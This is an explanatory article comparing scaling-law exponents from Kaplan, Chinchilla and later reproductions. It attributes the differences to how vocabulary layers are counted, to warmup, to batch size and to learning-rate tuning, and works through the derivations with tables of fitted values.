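# Why fitted scaling-law exponents differ between Kaplan, Chinchilla and later studies: the effect of loss, vocabulary and training objective

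## What a scaling exponent is and what Kaplan and Chinchilla reported

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of data it trains on and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers train many small models, record how well each one does, and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to predict the performance of a model that is too expensive to train more than once. For language models the curves are power laws, and the exponent matters most for planning because it determines how much a tenfold increase in resources improves performance.

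Most of the scaling exponents that people quote come from two studies. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, fitted power laws to transformer language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, repeated the exercise with larger models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The second study is usually called Chinchilla, after the 70-billion-parameter model the group trained to check its result. Both groups wanted to know how large a model should be for a fixed compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while the Chinchilla study found a power of about 0.5. Later studies found other values after changing the loss, the vocabulary or the training objective, and we need to compare definitions carefully to see which of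 these values really disagree.

### Tokens, loss and compute

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, mostly common words and fragments of words, and a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. The number of distinct tokens is the vocabulary size, V. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257, and tokens in their web text averaged 4.3 characters. Hoffmann and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,000.

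At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats at that position, and one that gives it a tenth has a loss of 2.30. A model that had learned nothing and gave every token equal probability would have a loss of ln V, where V is the vocabulary size. This is 10.8 nats for the 50,257-token vocabulary and 10.4 for the 32,000-token one, so losses in nats per token are not quite comparable between the two studies.

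Three quantities go on the other side of the formula. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A common approximation ties them together:

C = 6ND

The 6 in 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. The approximation leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Hoffmann and colleagues made a fuller count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion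 parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

With C fixed, doubling the size of the model means halving the number of training tokens. The lowest loss comes at some size between a very large model trained on few tokens and a very small model trained on many.

### The Kaplan laws

In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by the same amount, wherever one starts. Kaplan and colleagues reported for model size

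L = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which is 0.95. For a model of one billion parameters the formula gives 2.38 nats, and for two billion 2.25. It would take about 9,000 times as many parameters to halve the loss. On a graph with logarithmic axes a law like this is a straight line, and the exponent is its slope (with the sign reversed). Over a limited stretch one can also draw a straight line through a relationship that is not a power law at all. The slope of that line is a local exponent, and nothing guarantees it outside the stretch.

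The group found similar lines for the other two quantities. When data was the limit, the exponent was 0.095, so doubling the data multiplies the loss by 0.94. When compute was the limit and the model size was the best for each amount of compute, the exponent was 0.050, or 0.057 before a correction for batch size (the number of tokens a model processes between updates). The models had 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets had 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

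Kaplan et al. counted only non-embedding parameters in the model size N. This excluded the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The table's size is the vocabulary size V times the width of the model. They left it out because models of different depths followed one common trend without it but not with it.

Kaplan and colleagues also chose not to fit a loss floor. Under their formula, the loss approaches zero as N grows, which cannot be right because nobody can predict text perfectly. They wrote that the trends must eventually level off, but they saw no sign of this in the range they tested. They found that two of their laws would conflict at around 10^12 parameters and a loss of about 1.7 nats per token, and guessed that this might be near the true unpredictability of language. They put the uncertainty in the numerical values at a factor of ten either way.

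In a separate step, Kaplan et al. found the model size N that reached the lowest loss at each level of compute C, and these sizes followed N ∝ C^0.73. A calculation from their fitted formula for training curves gave an exponent of 0.71. Since C = 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens, an exponent of 0.73 for N implies D ∝ C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model should then be 5.4 times larger and train on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

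### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They counted all parameters, including embeddings. They estimated the allocation exponent, a in N ∝ C^a, in three ways.

- **Training curves.** They trained each model size four times, with training lengths that spanned a factor of 16. They smoothed the loss curves, picked 1,500 levels of compute, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each. A power law through the winners gave a = 0.50.

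- **IsoFLOP sweeps.** They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained models of many sizes at each one, with the token count set by the budget. Plotted against the logarithm of N, the final losses at one budget form a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best size, and fitted a power law through the nine lowest points. This gave a = 0.49.

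- **One formula for every run.** They fitted the final losses from all these runs with a single equation, and its exponents imply a = 0.46.

The sweep has become the popular one. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. The single equation, though, is what most people mean by the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^alpha + B/D^beta

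The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, alpha = 0.34 and beta = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The middle term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the last is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published exponents are rounded. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the more precise values 0.3392 and 0.2849 from comments in the Chinchilla paper's source files. Their own refit of the runs gave alpha = 0.35, beta = 0.37 and E = 1.82.

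The Kaplan size exponent, 0.076, describes the whole loss, while the Chinchilla size exponent, alpha = 0.34, describes only the part above the floor that more parameters can remove. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the original Chinchilla constants give a floor of 1.69 nats, a size term of 0.36 and a data term of 0.48, for a total of 2.53. Because the floor is two thirds of the total, the two exponents have much more similar effects on total loss than their values suggest. If data is unlimited, as the Kaplan size law assumes, doubling a one-billion-parameter model multiplies the total loss by 0.96 under the Chinchilla law and by 0.95 under the Kaplan law. Doubling a 70-billion-parameter model multiplies it by 0.99 under the Chinchilla law. The local exponent of the total loss therefore falls from 0.054 to 0.015 between those two sizes, while alpha stays at 0.34.

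The data exponents also differ in meaning. Kaplan and colleagues obtained the 0.095 fit by training one model on subsets of different sizes and stopping when its loss on held-out text no longer improved, so D was the size of a dataset that the model could train on many times. In the Chinchilla law, D is the number of tokens the model saw in training, and most runs made less than one full pass over their data.

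| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | 50,257 | 32,000 |
| Parameters in N | non-embedding only | all |
| Model sizes | 768 to 1.5 billion | 70 million to 16 billion |
| Loss floor | none | 1.69 |
| Size exponent | 0.076 | 0.34 |
| Data exponent | 0.095 | 0.28 |
| Compute-loss exponent | 0.050, no floor | 0.155, above the floor |
| Allocation exponent | 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.50 |

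### From two exponents to a recipe

The last two entries in the Chinchilla column follow from alpha and beta by a short calculation. Under a fixed budget, D = C/(6N), so the law becomes a function of N alone:

L = E + A/N^alpha + B·(6N/C)^beta

As N grows the middle term shrinks and the last one grows. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition

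alpha·A/N^alpha = beta·B/D^beta

At the best size, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by just as much as one percent more tokens. Solving for N gives

N = (alpha·A / beta·B)^(1/(alpha+beta)) · (C/6)^(beta/(alpha+beta))

The first factor is a constant. All the dependence on compute sits in the second, so the allocation exponent is

a = beta/(alpha + beta)

and D grows as C to the power 1 − a, which is alpha/(alpha + beta). Putting the best N and D back into the law shows how fast the best reachable loss falls. The size term shrinks as C^(−a·alpha) and the data term as C^(−(1−a)·beta), and both exponents work out to the same number:

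gamma = alpha·beta/(alpha + beta)

So L − E falls as C^(−gamma). With the unrounded constants, a is 0.46 and gamma is 0.155. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, use the same derivation and get a gamma of 0.178 from the refitted constants.

The exponent a depends only on the ratio of alpha to beta. If the two are equal, a is one half whether both are 0.1 or both are 0.4, but gamma is four times larger in the second case. Two studies can therefore agree on how to split a compute budget and still disagree widely about how much a larger budget will reduce the loss. A lower size exponent raises a, because extra parameters then reduce the loss more slowly and more of them are needed to keep pace with the data term. Neither a nor gamma depends on the constants A, B or E.

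This formula does not apply to the Kaplan exponents. It would give 0.095/(0.076 + 0.095), or 0.56, but the group measured 0.73. The formula holds for the additive law, and the 2020 study's combined law for size and data has a different form. That law adds a size term and a data term and then raises the sum to a power, so the benefit of extra data depends on model size, unlike in the Chinchilla law.

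On this point recent evidence favours the older shape. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated the interaction directly on a public grid of 404 training runs. An additive law requires it to be zero. They found it non-zero across the whole grid, mostly in the direction that makes growing size and data together better than growing either alone. Their remedy keeps Chinchilla's terms and adds one exponent, k:

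L = (A/N^alpha + B/D^beta)^k + E

This is the Chinchilla law when k = 1, and it has the form of the Kaplan law when E = 0 and beta = 1. On a second grid, which Videau and colleagues trained themselves, the average error on held-out runs far larger than the fitted ones fell from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. On the public grid it fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. The formula for a stays the same, because raising the sum to a power does not move its minimum. The fitted alpha and beta do change, so they can be interpreted only together with the formula they came from. Videau and colleagues report that, at the largest compute budgets, this law and the Chinchilla law recommend ratios of tokens to parameters that differ a hundredfold.

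### The conflict over 0.73 and 0.5

The allocation exponents are easier to compare than the loss exponents because both groups defined a in the same way, as the exponent relating the best model size to compute. With Chinchilla's value of about 0.5, ten times the compute should go to a model 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times as many tokens. With Kaplan's value of 0.73, the model should be 5.4 times larger and trained on 1.9 times as many tokens. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the two recommended model sizes diverge by a factor of nearly five.

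That gap is too large to be statistical noise. Hoffmann and colleagues resampled their runs and got a range of 0.46 to 0.53 for the isoFLOP estimate. They then repeated the sweep with the same tokeniser and found 0.50 for a web corpus and 0.53 for computer code.

They also tested the two laws directly. For a budget of 10^21 FLOPs, the 2020 law recommended 4.68 billion parameters and their own law recommended 2.86 billion, so they trained models with 4.74 and 2.80 billion. The smaller model reached a lower loss. At a much larger budget, they compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation. These comparisons show that the 2020 law made models too large at those budgets. They are weaker evidence about the exponent, because a recommendation at a single budget depends as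 much on the constant in front of the power law as on the exponent.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the parameters that the 2020 study left out of N and to its small models. This explanation works only if counting differently can change an exponent, and most changes in counting cannot.

### Which changes of measurement can move an exponent

Multiplying either quantity in a power law by a constant doesn't change the exponent. Taking logarithms turns L = k/N^alpha into ln L = ln k − alpha·ln N. If every loss doubles, the constant term grows by ln 2, so the line moves up but keeps the same slope. Converting nats to bits has the same kind of effect, because it multiplies every loss by 1.44. So does converting tokens to characters at a fixed ratio. At 4.3 characters per token, D becomes 4.3 times larger, and the loss per character is 4.3 times smaller than the loss per token. These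 conversions change E, A and B in the Chinchilla law, but not alpha, beta, a or gamma. The often-quoted 20 tokens per parameter becomes 86 characters per parameter, which describes the same models.

Adding a constant does change the exponent. For example, a quantity that starts at 1.00 and falls with an exponent of 0.34 reaches 0.79 after one doubling of N and 0.62 after two. Adding 2 to every value gives 3.00, 2.79 and 2.62, and the local exponent is then 0.10 over the first doubling and 0.09 over the second. A plain power law fitted to a short run of such numbers would have an exponent near 0.1, and the fit might well look good. Kaplan and colleagues described a case like this, in which a string of random tokens is appended to every text and the loss rises by a constant that no model can remove. They suggested that the distance from that noise floor would then be a more meaningful measure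 than the loss itself.

A multiplicative factor that varies with scale also changes the fitted exponent. For example, alpha changes if a team overcounts parameters by 50 percent for small models but counts them exactly for large ones, whereas a 10 percent overcount for every model leaves alpha unchanged.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately altered the parameter counts in the Chinchilla data and refitted the law each time. Multiplying every count by the same number, from a thousandth to a thousand, changed A but not alpha, except in two extreme cases where the fit broke down. Adding the same number to every count raised alpha from 0.199 to 0.481 as the added amount went from about minus 40 million to plus 40 million parameters. The smallest model has 42 million parameters, so these shifts nearly erase or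 double its count but barely change that of a 16-billion-parameter model. With a data exponent near 0.37, as in the refit, that range of alpha would lower *a* from about 0.65 to 0.43. Finally, they raised each count to a power s, so that the error grew with scale, and this divided alpha by s almost exactly.

These distortions are large, but the real mistakes in the Chinchilla data look milder. Schaeffer and colleagues found three possible readings of the published parameter counts. The readings differ by up to 15.2 percent, but the fitted constants hardly changed between them. The discrepancy affects every model in the set, by 7 percent on average, so it acts much like a constant factor.

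The isoFLOP method can also get the intercept wrong without changing the exponent. The loss curve at a fixed budget is not exactly a parabola, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola is slightly off the true best model size. Czech and colleagues showed on noise-free synthetic data that the fitted size is off by the same factor at every budget if the tested sizes are spread around the true optimum in the same way each time. The exponent is then exactly right, but the intercept is wrong, by 4.1 percent for the original Chinchilla constants and a wide spread of sizes. The approximation C = 6ND also has little effect on the exponent, at least for the models in the DeepMind check. The ratio between the approximate and full compute counts stays between 0.99 and 1.10 over a hundredfold range of sizes, which can shift an allocation exponent of 0.5 by about 0.01 at most.

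Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the constants in their laws, such as N_c, "depend on the vocabulary size and tokenization" and so have no fundamental meaning. They also assumed that a new vocabulary would "rescale the loss by an overall factor", which would leave every exponent unchanged. They could not check this assumption with their runs, which all used the same 50,257-token vocabulary.

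## Counting the vocabulary layers as parameters

The vocabulary also affects the fitted exponents through the parameter count. Transformers, the kind of neural network used in both studies, have two layers whose size depends on the vocabulary. The input table, which the 2020 study left out of N, holds V × d parameters in a model with a vocabulary of V tokens and width d. The output layer has the same shape and turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. The two can share one set of parameters, as they did in the 2020 models. The l layers between them hold about 12·l·d² parameters.

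Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of the parameter count because models trained almost to convergence then followed a common trend, except for one-layer models and models with extreme shapes. They took this as a sign that the table could be smaller without hurting performance. Leaving it out was reasonable for predicting how well a fully trained model will perform.

Excluding the embedding parameters from N was a worse choice for counting compute. Kaplan and colleagues used the same N in C = 6ND, which left out the output layer's operations. Looking up a token in the input table takes almost no compute, but computing V scores takes about 2Vd operations per token, or 6Vd including the backward pass. Kaplan and colleagues listed these operations in their breakdown but dropped them from the total.

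Leaving out the output layer hardly changes the compute estimate for a large model, but in a small model that layer accounts for most of the compute. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained a family of models whose smallest member has three layers and a width of 96. It has 0.33 million parameters in its ordinary layers and 4.84 million in its output layer, so training it takes about 16 times as much compute as the 2020 formula gives. Their largest model has 30 layers and a width of 1,504, and training it takes only 9 percent more compute than the formula gives. The 2020 formula therefore underestimated compute much more for small models than for large ones, which made small models look best at low budgets where larger ones were better. This error shrinks as the budget grows, so the best model size appears to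 grow faster than it really does.

### The cube-root term

Pearce and Song worked out how much this bends the exponent. They assumed that a model's width stays in a fixed proportion to its depth as it grows, and called the ratio A = d/l. (This A has nothing to do with the constant A in the Chinchilla law.) Kaplan and colleagues did not list their model shapes, but they had found that the loss barely depends on shape, and their plots suggested a typical ratio of about 40. If N again stands for the non-embedding parameters, then

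N = 12·l·d² = (12/A)·d³

so the width d is (A·N/12)^(1/3). The vocabulary layers add V·d parameters. The 2020 models also learned a separate list of d numbers for each position in the text, up to the context length h, which is the number of tokens the model reads at once. Adding both gives

total = N + w·N^(1/3), with w = (V + h)·(A/12)^(1/3)

The number of parameters in the ordinary layers grows with the cube of the width, while the number in the vocabulary layers grows in proportion to the width, so the vocabulary parameters scale as the cube root of the ordinary ones. Pearce and Song checked this against the models in the Chinchilla study. When they fitted the exponent instead of fixing it at one third, they got 0.34. The fitted w was 47,491, which implies a ratio A of 39.2.

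With A = 40, (A/12)^(1/3) is 1.49, so Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 and context length of 1,024 give a w of about 76,600. A model with 3 layers and a width of 120 has 0.52 million non-embedding parameters and 6.7 million parameters in total. With 12 layers and a width of 480, the counts are 33 million and 58 million, and with 40 layers and a width of 1,600, they are 1.23 billion and 1.31 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, the non-embedding count grows about 2,400-fold, but the total grows only about 200-fold.

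The vocabulary layers make up half of the model's parameters when N = w^(3/2). With A = 40, Kaplan's models reach this point at about 21 million non-embedding parameters, well within the range of sizes trained. A model that reads single bytes, with a vocabulary of 256 and no learned positions, reaches it at about 7,500, so whether to count the vocabulary layers would not matter in practice. With a vocabulary of 200,000, the point is at about 160 million.

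To get an exponent from this, Pearce and Song put the new expression for the total into the Chinchilla law. The data term stays as it was, because D = C/(6N) gives the true number of tokens as long as C and N leave out the same parameters. Only the size term changes. In very small models almost everything is vocabulary, so the total is about w·N^(1/3), and a size term that falls as total^(−alpha) falls as N^(−alpha/3). The size exponent is effectively a third of what it was, and the allocation exponent becomes

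a = beta/(alpha/3 + beta)

With the refitted Chinchilla constants, alpha = 0.348 and beta = 0.366, the optimal number of non-vocabulary parameters grows as compute to the power 0.76 in very small models, where the vocabulary layers hold most of the parameters. In very large models the vocabulary layers are negligible, and the usual formula, beta/(alpha + beta), gives an exponent of 0.51.

The exponent does not slide smoothly from one value to the other. When vocabulary layers dominate, one percent more non-embedding parameters adds only a third of a percent to the total. Once they no longer dominate, it adds nearly a full percent. Extra size therefore pays off better and better through the transition, and the best split of compute shifts towards larger models on top of their normal growth. The local exponent g rises before it falls. Pearce and Song's formula for it, with x = N^(2/3), is

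1/g = 1 − (1/beta)·(x + w/9)/(x + w/3) + ((alpha + 1)/beta)·(x + w/3)/(x + w)

With their value of w and the refitted constants, the formula gives these values.

| Non-embedding parameters | Total divided by non-embedding | Local allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 103 | 0.78 |
| 100 thousand | 23 | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 5.7 | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 1.2 | 0.61 |
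| 1 billion | 1.05 | 0.54 |

The peak is about 0.98, near 2 million parameters. A larger vocabulary moves the whole curve to the right. For a vocabulary of 200,000, and with the same alpha and beta, the local exponent is still about 0.64 at a billion parameters. (Pearce and Song take V as given, so the choice of the best vocabulary size is a separate problem.)

Kaplan and colleagues fitted one straight line across nearly this whole range. Pearce and Song imitated that fit without any new training runs. They used the Chinchilla law and the published model shapes to simulate training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion. They then applied the Chinchilla study's training-curve method, but with non-embedding compute. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones, against Kaplan's 0.73.

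The match is this close partly because of the range of model sizes. Averaged over models from 100 thousand to 10 million parameters, the formula gives about 0.9, and from 100 million to a billion it gives about 0.56. A study with a different mix of sizes would have found a different number, and none of these numbers would hold for a model the size of Chinchilla, whose vocabulary layers are about 0.3 percent of its parameters. The same change in counting also explains part of the gap between the two studies' compute-loss exponents, though the missing loss floor contributes too.

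Pearce and Song also trained five small models on a corpus of books, with between 0.8 and 4.6 million total parameters, a vocabulary of 50,257 and a context length of only 16 tokens. These runs gave an allocation exponent of 0.49 when counting total parameters and total compute, and 0.74 when excluding the vocabulary layers. This shows the effect clearly, but only at the smallest scale. With that vocabulary, a model with 0.8 million parameters can have an embedding width of at most about 16, and nearly all of its parameters are in the vocabulary table.

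### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed the difference in exponents to Kaplan and colleagues' learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's parameters. It usually rises from near zero during a warmup at the start of training, and often falls again during a decay at the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for nearly all their runs, with a warmup of 3,000 updates and a decay that reached zero after 250,000. Each update used 2^19 tokens (about 524,000), so the decay finished after about 131 billion tokens. To find a model's loss after five billion tokens, they took the loss at that point in a long run, when the learning rate was still high.

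Hoffmann and colleagues argued that these loss readings were too high, because a model whose learning rate had decayed by that point would have done better. If so, the 2020 analysis would undervalue short training runs. This would change the allocation exponent only if the penalty were worse at small budgets than at large ones. Small budgets would then favour small models trained for too long, and the estimated best model size would rise too fast as the budget grew.

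"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (the Chinchilla paper) supports only part of the argument that mismatched learning-rate schedules changed the fitted exponents. It tests decay schedules between 1 and 5 times as long as the training run and finds that overshooting by more than 25 percent clearly raised the loss. But it does not measure how this penalty varies with scale, and a penalty that is the same at every budget would not change the exponent.

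The Chinchilla paper gives model size as a second reason its exponents differ from Kaplan's. Most of the 2020 models were small, many with under 100 million parameters, while most of the Chinchilla study's models had more than 500 million. The paper reports that the sequence of best models curves slightly, so a line through the smallest third has a different slope from a line through the largest third. It counts the vocabulary layers in both parameters and compute, so leaving those layers out cannot explain this curve. Some dependence on scale seems to remain even with correct counting.

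Kaplan and colleagues also tested many learning-rate decay schedules on a model with 3 million parameters. They concluded that the choice was "mostly irrelevant" as long as the learning rate summed over the run was high enough and the schedule had a warmup and a final decay. These runs were trained to convergence. They cautioned that a short run might do better with a higher learning rate, which they had not tried.

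### Removing the differences one at a time

Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the 2020 result and then remove its peculiarities one by one. They analysed over 900 training runs with models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and a vocabulary of 50,432. They used two web-text datasets, OpenWebText2, which has about 30 billion tokens and resembles the data of Kaplan and colleagues, and RefinedWeb, which has about 600 billion and resembles about half of the Chinchilla mix. They ran isoFLOP sweeps at 12 compute budgets, doubling from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs, and found the best model size at each by interpolating between the measured losses instead of fitting parabolas.

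Their default parameter count, N, includes the output layer but not the input embedding table, because the table uses almost no compute. When they reproduced Kaplan's 2020 result, they excluded the output layer too and used Kaplan's batch size, warmup and decay.

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 settings, output layer not counted | 0.864 | 0.835 | 5 to 2,617 |
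| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 8 to 262 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 55 |
| Decay matched to each budget | 0.574 | 0.571 | 7 to 42 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 11 to 22 |

The last column gives the range of tokens per parameter at the best model size. Under the 2020 settings, this ratio appeared to be in the thousands for the best small models and only a few for the best large ones. Each correction narrows the range, and after the last one it is around the Chinchilla value of 20.

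Counting the output layer lowered the exponent by 0.165 on OpenWebText2, nearly half of the total drop. This is the effect Pearce and Song described, measured in training runs at the scale of the 2020 study.

Kaplan's warmup of 3,000 updates takes 1.57 billion tokens. A model with 5 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would see only 100 million tokens and would stop 6 percent of the way through the warmup, before the learning rate had risen far enough to be useful. At small budgets, the best choice was therefore a smaller model trained for long enough to finish the warmup. Once the budget allowed this, the best number of tokens grew slowly and the best model size grew quickly, which raised the exponent. Porian and colleagues fixed the problem by making the warmup last as many tokens as the model has parameters. For a model with 108 million parameters, any warmup from one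 to four times that length gave nearly the same loss. A warmup 16 times as long, which is close to Kaplan's setting for a model of this size, raised the loss by about 0.05 nats.

At these budgets, the best runs used at most 10 billion tokens. The learning-rate decay in the 2020 models was spread over 131 billion tokens, so it lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent in these runs and had almost no effect. Matching the length of the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only about 0.03.

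The fixed batch of 2^19 tokens was also too large for small models, which then trained for only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues used a separate sweep of 642 runs to find the best batch size and learning rate for each model size. They also tuned beta2, the setting that controls how long the optimiser averages over past gradients, because smaller batches give noisier gradients. The best batch grew from about 20 sequences of text for the smallest model to 640 for the largest. With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent was 0.518 on one dataset and 0.497 on the other.

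The last row of the table reaches the Chinchilla exponent without decay, which counts against the hypothesis about decay. Decay still lowers the loss, and by more at larger budgets, so there is good reason to use it. But it has little effect on how compute is divided between model size and data.

Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla law recommends, which may have favoured the Chinchilla answer. To check, they used the sweep to estimate how much each model would gain from tuning at other ratios. The correction moved the exponent by less than 0.032, and away from Kaplan's value. They also extrapolated the tuned law to Chinchilla's compute budget, roughly 23,000 times their largest, and predicted a model size within 15 percent of the real one.

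The size of each step in the table depends on the order of the steps, so the table can't show precisely how much each one contributed to the difference in exponents. On RefinedWeb, tuning the optimiser last lowered the exponent by 0.074. In a further experiment that tuned it while keeping the other 2020 settings, the exponent fell by 0.118, from 0.835 to 0.717.

### Why Kaplan reported 0.73 and measured 0.88

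That further experiment also explains why the exponent in the first row of the table, 0.864, is far from Kaplan's 0.73 but close to 0.88, the raw value in the 2020 study. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their fixed batch was too large for some models, and they corrected for it afterwards with a rule that some of them had worked out in an earlier study of batch size.

The rule says that there is a critical batch size, above which adding more tokens to each update mostly wastes compute. They estimated it as

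B_crit = 2 × 10^8 / L^(1/0.21)

tokens, where L is the loss. They then converted the compute they had spent, at batch size B, into the compute they would have needed with a much smaller batch:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

A poorly trained model with a loss of 6 nats has a critical batch of about 39,000 tokens. The actual batch was 13 times larger, so the formula divides the compute by 14. For a model with a loss of 3 nats, the critical batch is about 1.07 million tokens, and the formula divides the compute by only 1.5. The correction therefore shifts the low-compute runs much further down the compute axis than the high-compute runs. The same range of model sizes then covers a wider range of compute, so the slope falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

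Porian and colleagues got nearly the same exponent, 0.717, by training with better batch sizes. They still left the output layer out of the parameter count and kept the long warmup. Kaplan's exponent therefore already includes a fair correction for batch size, but it still reflects the uncounted output layer and the overlong warmup.

### Where the two accounts differ

Pearce and Song say that how the vocabulary layers are counted, together with the use of small models, explains most of the gap between the exponents, and that optimisation schedules matter little. Porian and colleagues attribute a large part of the gap to warmup and tuning. The two groups worked independently at about the same time, and their evidence conflicts less than these summaries suggest.

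Pearce and Song tested four schedules on their five small models, counting total parameters each time. Using the same learning rate for every model, with no decay, gave an exponent of 0.58. Choosing the best learning rate for each model, still with no decay, gave 0.49. Adding a single decay, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, gave 0.46, and a separate decay for each of six training lengths, as in the Chinchilla study, gave 0.49. Switching from Kaplan's schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent slightly, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

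Both groups found that decay has little effect on the exponent and that a badly tuned learning rate raises it. They differ on warmup, which Pearce and Song did not vary. Porian and colleagues point out that this is why Pearce and Song arrived near 0.73 and not near the raw 0.88. The two groups still disagree about how to explain the 0.73. Pearce and Song get 0.74 to 0.78 from the counting error alone, whereas Porian and colleagues needed both the counting error and the long warmup to get 0.717. A run with a tuned optimiser and a short warmup that leaves only the output layer out of the count would settle the disagreement. Pearce and Song's small experiment comes close to this and gave 0.74, but it used about a thousandth of the compute of the 2020 study. Neither group reports such a run at the larger scale.

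I find Porian and colleagues' explanation of the 2020 numbers more convincing, since they trained models at the relevant scale and could add or remove each fault separately. Pearce and Song's formula is more useful for other studies, because it predicts the size of the counting error for any vocabulary and any range of model sizes.

Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right about the learning-rate schedule, which includes warmup as well as decay, because the warmup turned out to matter. But they varied only the decay in the experiment they cited as evidence, and Porian and colleagues note that later authors also took the hypothesis to be about decay.

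### Reproductions from 2026

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) supports the part about counting. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained transformers with only two layers, widths from 64 to 2,048 and a context length of 100 on web text. When they counted the vocabulary table as parameters, the best model size and the best number of tokens grew with compute at nearly the same rate, with a ratio of 0.94 between the two exponents. When they left it out, the exponents were 0.742 for size and 0.386 for data, which they compare to Kaplan's 0.73 and 0.27.

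The match with Kaplan's exponents is good for size and looser for data. If C = 6ND, the two exponents should add up to 1, but these add up to 1.13. Their ratio is 1.9, compared with 2.7 for Kaplan's. Some difference is expected because these models all have the same depth. With two layers, N grows with the square of the width, so the vocabulary layers grow as the square root of N rather than the cube root. The vocabulary layers also hold a large share of the parameters throughout the set. Even the widest model has about 103 million parameters in its vocabulary table and 101 million in its ordinary layers.

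Barkeshli and colleagues recovered both results without changing the learning-rate schedule, and suggest that schedules may matter more for deeper models. I doubt that depth is the reason, because the long warmup in Porian and colleagues' runs did the most damage to the smallest models, which had only three to five layers. Barkeshli and colleagues' runs never had the problem that Porian and colleagues had to fix, since they used a warmup of 2 percent of each run, a decay that ended with the run, and a sweep over 14 learning rates.

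The counting effect also appears outside ordinary transformers. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) covers networks whose units communicate in pulses, and reports three fits to the same runs. The allocation exponent was 0.75 when excluding the vocabulary layers, 0.62 when counting by the compute spent on matrix multiplications, and 0.56 when counting all parameters. All three fits had an R² of about 0.996, so the quality of the fit can't be used to tell which convention a study has used. Repeating runs with different random seeds shifted the exponent by less than 0.01.

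### Which count to use

Pearce and Song recommend counting total parameters and total compute. They argue that the vocabulary table should count towards a model's size because, besides translating tokens into numbers, it stores a good deal of knowledge about words, such as where places are and when events happened. Kaplan's plots of converged models support leaving the table out, since depth stopped mattering once it was excluded from the parameter count. Both arguments concern what makes a model capable, but setting a compute budget also requires knowing how much compute a model uses.

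It is clearer how to count these layers when estimating compute. The output layer uses substantial compute and belongs in C, while the input table uses almost none. If the two share weights, as in the 2020 models, counting the table once gives the right compute. If they are separate, counting both overstates compute, by almost a factor of two in the smallest models. Hoffmann and colleagues' operation count treats the input table as a full matrix multiplication, which makes little difference at the sizes they trained.

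Counting the vocabulary layers in compute but not in model size distorts the exponent more than leaving them out of both. In very small models, the total parameter count grows roughly as C^0.5 and in proportion to the width, while the non-embedding parameters grow as the cube of the width. The reported exponent would then be about 1.5, even for models that follow the Chinchilla recipe exactly.

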